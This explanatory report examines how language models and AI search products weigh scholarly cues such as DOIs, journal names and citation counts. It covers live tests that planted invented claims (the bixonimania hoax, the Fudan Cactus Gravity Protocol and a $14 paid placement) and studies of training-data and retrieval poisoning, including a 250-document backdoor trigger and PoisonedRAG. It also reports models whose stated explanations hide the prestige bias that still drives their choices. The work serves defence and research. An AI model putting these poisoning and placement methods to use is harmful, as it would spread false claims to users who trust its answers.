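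Visible labels would leave more of the decision to the reader. Asta already marks text that comes from the model's memory, so it could also mark sources that are retracted or have no known review. According to Singh and colleagues, clicking on a citation shows the paper's title, its authors, a link to its Semantic Scholar page and often the supporting excerpt. Readers have to look further to find out whether anyone reviewed the paper.

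These would be only as reliable as the records behind them, like source labels in training data. In Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa's first round, 23 of the 262 references didn't name a venue.

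## Whether models trust a claim more when it looks scholarly

If a search returns both the Vasquez paper and a passage that contradicts it, the model's answer depends on how much weight it gives each. The model might give the fake paper more weight because of a professional style, a named authority such as a journal or institution, or a high citation count. The most useful experiments change one of these cues while keeping the claim the same.

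### False claims in clinical language

The largest study, published by Omar, Sorin and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, is about medicine and used doctors' notes rather than papers. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false health claims. Some prompts came from social media and public forums. Others were real hospital discharge notes to which the team had added one false recommendation, or invented patient cases that physicians had checked. Each prompt appeared once in neutral form and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning.

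Models failed to challenge false claims about 9% of the time in casual wording and about 46% of the time in clinical language, according to Particle News' *Lancet study finds popular chatbots endorse harmful medical myths when phrased clinically*. Particle News describes these as the same misinformation in two styles, but the study's design suggests that the casual posts and the discharge notes contained different claims. One myth was that rectal garlic supports the immune system, and a model's training data may well include debunkings of it. A false line in a discharge note is new to the model, and the rest of the note is true. Some of the gap could therefore come from the claims rather than the style.

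The fallacy prompts allow a cleaner comparison because they keep the claim the same. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that most fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, but that an appeal to authority made them more likely to accept it. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, GPT-4o was the least susceptible model, and models fine-tuned for medicine did worse than general ones.

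### Style and document type

An early experiment found almost no benefit from scholarly style. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, by giving them two web passages with opposite answers. The researchers measured how often the model's answer agreed with each passage, before and after another model edited the passages. Adding scientific references or technical language either had no effect or made the model slightly less likely to agree with a passage. Adding a sentence that said the text was about the question made agreement considerably more likely.

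That test used models that are now old, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and gave them only plain text, without a web address or publication date. A passage with added references was still recognisable as part of a web page.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) measured how often agents that search and write reports adopted false conclusions from planted misleading documents. The average rate was 61.0% when the document looked like a research paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. Papers had the highest rate and posts the lowest in all six combinations of agent and model. The authority of the source mattered less, with the rate falling from 61.0% for high-authority sources to 46.2% for low-authority ones.

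Blogs did better than news articles, which is odd because newspapers have editors and most blogs don't. The agents may have responded to the amount of technical detail in a document as well as to its prestige. That would still help the Vasquez paper, because a chatbot can supply as much technical detail as anyone wants.

A small medical study suggests that whether stronger models accept a false finding depends on how it is presented. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a model first committed to a reading of an image and then received a false finding, either as output from a software tool or as prose attributed to a person. The weakest model usually switched to the false finding in both conditions. The strongest switched in 7.7% of cases with the tool output and 76.9% with the prose. These percentages are consistent with 1 and 10 cases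 out of 13, so they are very rough. The study also changed the source and the format together, so it can't separate the effect of a human name from the effect of prose.

### Named sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided the reputations of real institutions by inventing both the facts and the sources. A model saw two tables that disagreed about, for example, a fictional person's date of birth, and had to choose an answer. The researchers measured how far naming the sources shifted that choice:

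Source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability without sources and 65% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

Thirteen open models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Giving a person an academic title helped only slightly. Repetition had a much larger effect. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a government agency's. Repetition worked even when both copies came from the same user, shifting the preference by 30 points on average. A fake paper with copies in a repository, on ResearchGate and on a false journal's website could benefit in the same way if an answer engine doesn't remove duplicates.

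*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between research articles with equivalent content that were attributed to different real journals. The models' preferences depended on the topic. They chose an article attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. They also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which is an h-index for a journal's recent papers.

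This is a fairly sensible use of journal names, but hijackers can misuse it. Khan and colleagues found that models usually treat a web address like the publication it belongs to if the two look similar, and warn that an impersonator could exploit this.

Both of those experiments gave the models prepared texts. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the live web. The tasks included 2,536 requests for scholarly papers. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page. A score of +10 means that a model picked a site's results 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

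| Source | Lowest and highest score among the 12 models |
|---|---|
| PMLR (machine learning conference papers) | +16 to +46 |
| arXiv | +16 to +34 |
| ScienceDirect | −1 to +18 |
| ResearchGate | −11 to +19 |
| Medium | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit | −38 to −21 |

Every model favoured arXiv's preprints over the mostly reviewed papers on ScienceDirect, so the models were evidently not rewarding peer review as such. The preference is understandable, because many of the requests concerned AI, and researchers in that field post much of their important work on arXiv. Zenodo was not among the 20 most common sources, and the results for ResearchGate were mixed, so it is hard to say how models would treat a typical self-deposited work.

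Song and colleagues then swapped the displayed sources of two papers without changing the titles or text. A paper's chance of being selected was 9 to 21 percentage points higher with a favoured source than with a disfavoured one, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the source's name itself affects selection.

Authority affects what models say about facts as well as which papers they pick. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models answered exam questions after seeing someone endorse an answer. As the endorser's rank rose, for example from medical student to board-certified physician, wrong endorsements misled the models more and made them more confident in their mistakes. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models moved slightly towards clearly false claims as the named source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. For claims stated in absolute terms,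 a more prestigious source had the opposite effect.

Nobody seems to have tested a DOI on its own, by adding one to a passage and changing nothing else.

### Citation counts

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested citation counts together with other signs of prestige. They gave eight models 250 questions about computer science, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best one. In one version, they swapped the venues, citation counts, authors' h-indexes and affiliations of prominent and obscure papers but kept the titles and abstracts. The models' choices changed in 39.2% of cases.

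Some of those changes may be chance, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. The choices also moved towards the more prestigious label only 40.9% of the time. But chance doesn't explain why the papers that were actually prominent fell from 52.1% of recommendations to 32.5% when they lost their labels, while the most obscure group rose from 11.8% to 20.2%.

In a pilot with three small models, the venue was the most influential single factor, with 35% of the total weight. The authors' median and highest h-indexes together had 48%, the citation count had 14%, and the institution had 3%. Faking the journal would therefore influence a model's judgment more than faking the university.

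Buying citations may not help much at this stage. Jinadu and colleagues also gave middling papers an elite venue and affiliation, h-indexes of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citation counts. The models picked the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance. That chance figure is hard to reconcile with the described setup of one inflated paper among ten, which would give 10%. However, middling papers' share of recommendations rose by only 2 percentage points, which also suggests a small effect.

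Models prefer highly cited work more strongly when they suggest references from memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 language technology papers and had six models fill the gaps. The models' suggestions had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real works cited by ten models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. An earlier study, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), found the opposite, but it compared the models' suggestions with a field's most important papers, a much higher standard than an ordinary reference list.

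These results do not show that the models looked at a citation count. A famous paper appears many times in the training data, so a model is more likely to reproduce its title than that of a newly uploaded fake.

### When form stops being good evidence

Paying attention to the source usually makes sense, since a model that ignored sources would give a Reddit comment as much weight as a clinical trial. In *Who Endorsed It?*, expert endorsements improved the models' accuracy when the experts were right.

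Song and colleagues showed how a model can learn this habit. They trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented shop names, always rewarding the choice that better met the customer's request. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even between equally good products. The models developed no preference when each shop had the better product half the time. A model could learn to favour journals in the same way, from texts written when a journal article was usually the better source, and would still favour them after the journals changed.

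Bayes' rule shows how much a sign such as a DOI should count:

Odds that a claim is true, given a DOI = odds beforehand × (share of true claims with a DOI ÷ share of false claims with a DOI)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A DOI is strong evidence if the ratio is high and no evidence if it is 1. In an invented example, 1,000 documents each make one claim, of which 500 are true and 500 false. At first only reviewed articles have DOIs, and these make 400 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. Then people start depositing the remaining documents without review, and three of every four deposits make a false claim.

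| Unreviewed deposits | Share of all documents with a DOI | True claims with a DOI | False claims with a DOI | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a claim with a DOI is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 400 | 40 | 10.0 | 91% |
| 120 | 21% | 430 | 130 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 360 | 45% | 490 | 310 | 1.6 | 61% |

A reader who ignored DOIs would expect half the claims to be true. A DOI raises that to 91% in the first row but only 61% in the last, although the reviewed articles are equally good in both. A model that had learned from the first row would still be 91% confident in a claim with a DOI.

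The example treats a DOI from a journal and a DOI from a repository as the same sign of credibility. A reader who can tell them apart can keep trusting the journal's DOI and give the repository's less weight. An invented journal title in a repository record does so much harm because it makes the two harder to tell apart. Signs that are hard to fake, such as an independent laboratory's report of the same result, stay reliable for longer.

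### Newer models and better instructions

Newer models are not consistently better. Jinadu and colleagues found that recommendations changed in 22% to 27% of cases for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 33% to 63% for five small open models. But Song and colleagues found stronger source preferences in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones, and Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models. In *Who Endorsed It?*, models that reason step by step before answering were about as easy to mislead as the others.

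These findings may be compatible. A more capable model is better at judging an abstract, so it relies less on the label when the papers differ in quality. It has also learned more about which sources have a good reputation, and this can determine its choice when the papers are equally good. A fabricated paper that reads as well as a real one is closer to the second case.

Telling a model to ignore prestige has had limited success. Jinadu and colleagues tried two instructions, with these results across all eight models:

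| Instruction | Recommendations that changed with the labels | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Judge only the technical contribution | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Ignore all signs of prestige and use only the abstract | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The milder instruction made the three leading models slightly worse, though the effect was statistically significant only for the three together. Both instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more than they reduced its influence on the models' choices, so someone who checked only the explanations would think the problem was nearly solved. Khan and colleagues similarly found that, with news articles, telling models not to favour any source did little to reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

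Schuster and colleagues asked models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition. This helped, but often not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. They then fine-tuned a small model to give the same answer whether or not a passage appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences. Such training could protect against many copies of one fake, but not against a hijacked journal, because it deliberately preserves the preference for reputable names.

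Supplying a missing fact may work better than a general warning. Song and colleagues noticed that when a product's price was missing, models assumed a favoured shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference for that shop by 3 to 28 points, whereas telling the models that the shop had nothing to do with the price changed almost nothing. For a scholarly paper, the missing fact would often be whether anyone had reviewed it. A label on each source could supply this fact to both the model and the reader, but Song and colleagues tested their remedies only on shopping.

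## Tests with invented claims in live AI systems

In most experiments that test which sources models rely on, researchers give the models texts they have prepared themselves. To test whether a false claim can travel from a public website into an ordinary user's AI answer, researchers have to publish one and wait to see whether it appears. A Swedish researcher did this with an invented disease, and a team at Fudan University in China did it with a series of invented concepts and products.

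### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students where language models get their data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted a clear case that could be traced through the whole process. She invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light supposedly turns the eyelids pink. In mid-March 2024 her team published two posts about it on the blogging site Medium, and two papers followed on Preprints.org.

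The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), claims that a program can diagnose bixonimania from photographs with 92% accuracy, and that about 1 in 90,000 people have it. The server's record lists the authors as Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, none of whom exist. According to that record, Preprints.org received the paper on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online with a DOI the next day. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 6 May and describes a trial in which a blue lamp darkened the skin around people's eyes.

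The text of both papers reveals that they are fake. The first states in its results section that "this entire paper is made up", and the second describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both include thanks to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in "advanced trickery". The second paper also sorts people into skin types with letters up to Z, although the standard scale has six numbered types, which a dermatologist might have noticed. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

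But neither abstract states plainly that the study is invented. Many indexes hold only a paper's abstract, and a system that read only the first paper's abstract would have found a prevalence, an accuracy figure and a call for more research.

The first paper also cites the team's Medium account, under the name of a "Bixonimania Research Foundation", and marks the reference as fictional. A program that missed the word "fictional" could count the blog and the paper as two independent sources.

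Nature reported on the experiment in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of that report's chatbot answers, all given in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. According to the careers website Academic Jobs, Perplexity gave the prevalence as one in 90,000. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

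In the second kind of conversation, according to Osmanovic Thunström, the chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis or an allergy. She would reply that she had no pain, spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot suggested bixonimania only after it had ruled out everything else. A user who didn't know what to look for might have stopped at conjunctivitis.

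### What the dates rule out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | Two posts on Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe the disease |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in the journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
| 11 March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then treats it as real a few days later |
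| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

The second preprint wasn't online in April 2024, so it cannot explain any of that month's answers. The first could explain only answers from the last five days of the month. If a chatbot described the disease before then, it must have relied on the Medium posts or made something up. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised by how seriously the systems seemed to take the preprints, but the Medium posts may have been enough to produce the earliest answers.

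Perplexity's figure is the best sign that a preprint influenced an AI answer, because it matches the first abstract. But the figure could also have come from one of the Medium posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", which may have given the same number.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data from Common Crawl. This is unlikely for the April 2024 answers, since a developer would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it within about six weeks. A much simpler explanation is that Copilot and Perplexity, which search the web before they answer, found the posts that way. By 2026 a model could also have learned the word in training.

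The experiment had no control group. A chatbot that doesn't recognise the name of a disease may guess a definition, and the team could have measured this by asking the same questions about a second invented disease that nobody had written about. McGill University's test of Consensus came close to such a control, but it used a different tool and a different disease.

Nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light, or the reverse, so if a user mentioned only one and the chatbot supplied the other, it had almost certainly found the team's text. If the user mentioned both, the chatbot may simply have repeated the link from the question. The complete prompts would therefore be more informative than the quoted answers.

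### The citation in *Cureus*

The experiment's firmest result is that human researchers cited one of its preprints in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in *Cureus*, covers 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. Patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time. In discussing this finding, the article describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint.

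The reference gave the preprint's real title, its listed authors and a working address, so a program that searches for non-existent references would have passed it. The title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design", and anyone who opened the link would have seen the made-up participants, so apparently nobody involved read the preprint carefully.

In *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) takes such citations as a sign that some researchers let AI find their references. That may have happened here, but an ordinary search for eyelid pigmentation and screens could also have turned up the preprint, which supplied the support the article's discussion needed.

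Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal retracted the article 16 months after publication, after Nature contacted the journal. The editor's notice, *Retraction* (2026), identifies three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and says that the staff no longer have confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. It doesn't accuse anyone of inventing the patients. The three authors disagree with the retraction.

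Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots more confident about the disease. This is plausible, since an answer engine could now find a reviewed article on the subject, but the published chatbot answers don't include a comparison from shortly before and after the article appeared.

In March 2026, ChatGPT called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" in an answer to Nature, but a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. Two contradictory answers are too few to show whether that is true on average. At the time, both preprints and the *Cureus* article were still online without a warning, so a search could have found apparent evidence that the disease exists.

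The test has since become much easier because a search for the word now returns news stories about the hoax. A correct answer may show only that a chatbot can find those stories.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more controlled set of tests at Fudan University. They first put 120 questions to ten AI search products, four from the English-language market (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six from the Chinese market, and recorded which websites the answers cited. The 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of all citations, depending on the product.

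Many of these sites let anyone publish. The researchers opened accounts and tried to post on 22 of them, and found low or medium barriers on 15. Most showed a new post within minutes.

They then invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which supposedly reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. They attributed it to a white paper, with a serial number, from an institute that doesn't exist. Before posting anything, they checked that the AI products and ordinary web searches returned nothing about it. The odd details served as tracers, because an answer that mentioned 94.7% could only have got the figure from the posts. Unlike laboratory poisoning tests, which usually insert documents directly into the collection a system searches, this test depended on the search products finding the posts on their own.

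The researchers published one article about the protocol on each of nine sites. They did the same for an invented keyboard and for the opinion that AI will soon replace junior programmers. Eight of the ten products cited an article about the protocol within seven days. This is probably the test in Southern's news story, which mentioned only four tools.

| Topic | Products that cited it | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
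|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages overstate the overall rates because they count answers only from the day each product first cited a planted article and leave out products that never did. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a detail from one.

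A system could cite an article without repeating its claims. Once Perplexity had found the articles about the protocol, it cited them in 37% of its answers but never repeated their details. Doubao, a Chinese product owned by ByteDance, repeated the details in 66% of its answers. An answer that mentioned a detail only to question it would count as repeating it, so the repetition figures don't measure how often a system presented the details as true.

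The protocol probably did best because nobody else had written about it, whereas plenty of other material covers programmers and AI. Liu and colleagues suggest this but point out that the topics also differed in other ways. However, the keyboard was just as new and did much worse.

They repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, and posted about each on three sites. AI products cited or repeated nine of the ten within a week. The exception was a storage box whose name the products apparently misread. DeepSeek cited none of the ten. Across all 2,100 answers, including those from before the first citation, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a detail.

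### Where a post appears, and how many there are

To test whether the choice of website mattered, the researchers wrote five matched pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations. They posted one article in each pair on a site that AI products often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an AI answer. The most successful of the less-cited sites needed 20 posts before any AI product cited one, and no AI product cited any of the 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site within a week.

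Publishing more posts increased citations less than using a better site. On the Chinese portal Sohu, a topic with one article received 24 citations and a topic with 20 articles received 128, or about five times as many citations from 20 times as many articles. This comparison is rough because each article count was tested with a different invented product. The travel test has a similar weakness because it had only five pairs, with different websites in each. But the difference between one post and 40 is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

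The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol four days later.

### A citation for $14

Companies already sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means getting clients mentioned or cited in AI answers. Liu and colleagues found 13 such providers, with entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offer to write content and monitor AI answers about the client. Some also spread posts over several websites (three providers according to the study's text, six according to its table).

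The researchers then tried a cheaper service. They invented a scientific imaging technique called PedoSAT, posed as scientists seeking more attention for a recent publication, and paid $14. Within 28 minutes, the seller had put 13 posts on five Chinese websites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the invented details, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

This test covered one purchase and one AI product, so it is not evidence of how often such services succeed. It does show that the buyer needs no technical skill. The seller rewrote the material, supplied accounts with existing posting histories, and asked for no proof that the research existed.

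Someone who has bought citations for a paper could also buy this service to make the paper's claims easier for a general search product to find.

### From posting sites to repositories

The Fudan tests used blogs, news portals and video sites, so their percentages don't apply to Zenodo or SSRN, though some of the findings probably do.

A new subject should have an advantage anywhere, because a search for an invented name returns only what its inventor wrote. Bixonimania had this advantage too. The Vasquez paper would be less likely to succeed, since its claim about battery coatings has to compete with real research. A fraudster could avoid that competition by giving the coating an invented name and promoting it.

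The choice of site should matter for papers too. A fake paper on a site that AI products already cite often, such as PubMed Central or arXiv, would probably be more likely to appear in AI answers than the same file on a personal website. Zenodo's likely rank is less clear. It initially hides new users' uploads from search engines, so a fake there might take longer to appear than a post on Sohu.

Citations of a paper that a repository has removed could linger in the same way.

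Neither experiment shows that scholarly form helped. The Fudan team gave every article at least three signs of authority, such as statistics, quotations or links, and never tested a version without them. In the bixonimania case, the papers differed from the blog posts in their text, website, date and DOI all at once.

### How to test the effect of a DOI

An experiment could separate these influences by publishing comparable claims in different forms.

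| Version | What it adds to the previous one |
|---|---|
| 1. Nothing online | Shows how often AI products make up an answer |
| 2. Plain web page | The claim itself |
| 3. Same text set out as a paper, on the same website | Scholarly form |
| 4. Same paper and website, with a registered DOI | The DOI |
| 5. Same paper, with a DOI, in an open repository | The repository and the indexes that copy from it |

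A university that registers DOIs for its own website could produce version 4. Without it, a test could only compare a web page with a repository upload, and any difference might come from the repository's reputation rather than the DOI.

Each claim should appear in only one version, chosen at random. The researchers would ask the AI systems about all the claims before and after publication, sometimes naming the invented concept and sometimes only describing the problem it supposedly solves. Where a product allows it, they should ask with web search on and off, to separate what the model retrieved through search from what it learned in training. They would count citations, repeated details and warnings separately.

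If version 4 did better than version 3, the DOI would have an effect of its own. If only version 5 did better, the benefit would come from the repository or the indexes. If versions 3 to 5 did no better than the plain page, scholarly form would not be helping false claims get into AI answers, though it could still make readers more likely to believe them.

Such a test would need many claims. Answers about one claim tend to resemble each other, so a thousand answers about a single invention are still only one case. A common rule of thumb gives the number of claims needed for each version:

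n ≈ 16 × (SD ÷ d)²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the citation rate varies from claim to claim. In the Fudan team's second test, the rates for the ten inventions ranged from 0% to 58%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 20-point difference would take about 10 claims per version. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 41 per version, or 164 for versions 2 to 5.

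### The ethics of planting false claims

Publishing 164 false claims to study such claims is hard to justify unless they are harmless, and both teams had some trouble meeting that condition.

Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. The condition was mild and the papers were full of jokes. But *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* said that doctors often confuse the disease with conjunctivitis, and that glasses with a blue-light filter cure most patients within two weeks. The chatbots didn't pass on the jokes, so someone with a real eye infection who heard these claims from one could have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor.

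The preprints also stayed up for nearly two years, although the first chatbot answers came within weeks. Reuther asks whether the team should have left them online. If the team had removed them in the summer of 2024, it would probably have missed the *Cureus* citation, which is the most informative part of the experiment. But other people bore the risk, including three doctors who lost a publication. The doctors were responsible for reading what they cited, though they hadn't agreed to be part of the test.

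Preprints.org accepted the second paper (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) in two days. It later withdrew the paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content", according to the withdrawal notice.

The Fudan team set stricter limits. It excluded health, finance, politics and public safety, deleted its own posts within four weeks of each phase, and later checked whether the AI products still repeated them. It also told all ten companies what it had found and kept its templates for writing the posts private. But it could only ask the seller and the websites to remove the 13 posts it had bought.

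The travel articles in Liu and colleagues' study were also less harmless than its rules suggest. The researchers write that they avoided safety and medical claims, but some articles described real places as having polluted coastal water, toxic gas or poor restaurant hygiene. They included these details as tracers and did not set out to check their accuracy.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing in private, as Omar's team did when it put false health claims into prompts that no patient would see. Such a test shows how a model treats a claim it has already received, but not whether the claim would reach the model through a repository, an index and a search engine.

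Another option is to publish true claims, since a tracer needs to be new and easy to recognise but doesn't have to be false. A laboratory could measure something trivial that nobody has measured before, such as how long 164 kinds of string take to dry, and publish each result in one of the versions above. An AI product that repeated a result would give its user correct information. These deposits would also comply with Zenodo's rules, which forbid invented data. The test would show how much a DOI or a repository helps a claim reach AI answers, but not whether an AI product can recognise a false claim.

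## Deliberate poisoning through scholarly-looking documents

A data poisoner wants users to believe false claims, whereas the researchers who published an invented disease and invented products wanted to see where the claims would turn up. Suppose the company that sells the coating in the Vasquez paper had uploaded the paper, hoping that AI systems would recommend its product. It would not need access to any AI company, and could use a free repository account and a chatbot that writes the paper in minutes. Getting the paper into a training corpus or search collection would be harder, as would making it outweigh other material on the subject.

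Laboratory studies deal mostly with that last step. Researchers usually put the poisoned documents directly into the corpus or collection, so their results show how much damage a document can do once it is there, but not how likely it is to get there.

### How many documents a training attack needs

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter,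 the usual amount, and the others on half or twice as much.

Each poisoned document combined ordinary text with a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

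The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them had 420,000. Their share of a corpus is:

Share = (documents × tokens per document) ÷ tokens in the corpus

| Model | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.001% share | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 240 | 24,000 |
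| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 830 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,500 | 155,000 |
| Olmo 3's training mix | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 35,000 | 3.5 million |

If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training documents, larger models would be safer. At 0.1%, poisoning the Olmo 3 mix would take 3.5 million documents, which a repository would surely notice. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number, 250 documents are enough in every row. The suspect papers on Zenodo number more than six times that, and nearly all were uploaded in two months.

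The last row is an extrapolation. The Olmo 3 mix is about 23 times as large as the largest corpus in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still work at that size. Souly and colleagues did train some of the smaller models on twice the usual amount of text and got similar results.

The effect may also fade. In another experiment, the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. The team did not test whether either behaviour survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

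### A trigger is easier to teach than a false belief

Making a model write gibberish is a different goal from convincing its users that a coating works. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that need a trigger, such as a secret phrase, from attacks that work on unmodified questions. The Vasquez paper would have to work without a trigger, because people asking about batteries won't type one.

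False claims about battery coatings are harder to plant than a made-up trigger. The trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so every document that contains it trains the model in the same direction. Battery coatings appear in many papers, some of which would contradict the fakes. A larger corpus will probably contain more of these contradictions, so an attacker may need more fakes. Fewer papers would contradict claims about a coating with an invented name, so 250 documents might be a better estimate there, but this is a guess.

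A quality classifier would probably reject many gibberish documents, but a fluent false paper can score well.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training corpus, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the attack.

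0.001% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's is about 35,000 documents of the length Souly's team used. The two studies don't contradict each other, since one measured false medical claims as a share of the training data and the other measured the number of documents used to plant a trigger. But a developer can't combine them to work out how many false papers would change a large model's answer about batteries.

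Alber and colleagues' supplement shows that PubMed Central and paper abstracts account for most of the medical concepts in The Pile. This makes scholarly text an attractive target for someone who wants to spread medical falsehoods. But replacing text in a copy of the corpus is much easier than getting articles into PubMed Central, though some articles from predatory journals do get in.

The team also proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of links between things like drugs and diseases. According to Hackster's *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, this could catch about 90% of the harmful content.

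The check depends on the graph's accuracy, and a fabricated abstract can corrupt a graph that software builds from the literature. Junwei Yang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, with a graph built from about 3.8 million papers. Adding a single fabricated abstract could raise 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested from the top 1,000 to the top ten in relevance. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to a self-deposit, because the false claim appears in a paper's abstract and the software gives it weight regardless of who reviewed it. Experts who check each link by hand would be harder to fool.

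### One false document in a search collection

An attacker who targets retrieval doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. Much of the research on these attacks builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack by Wei Zou and colleagues that adds a few documents for each question the attacker wants answered wrongly. The documents repeat the question so that a search will find them. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues ran the attack with five documents per question, and a basic system gave the attacker's answer 72.6% of the time.

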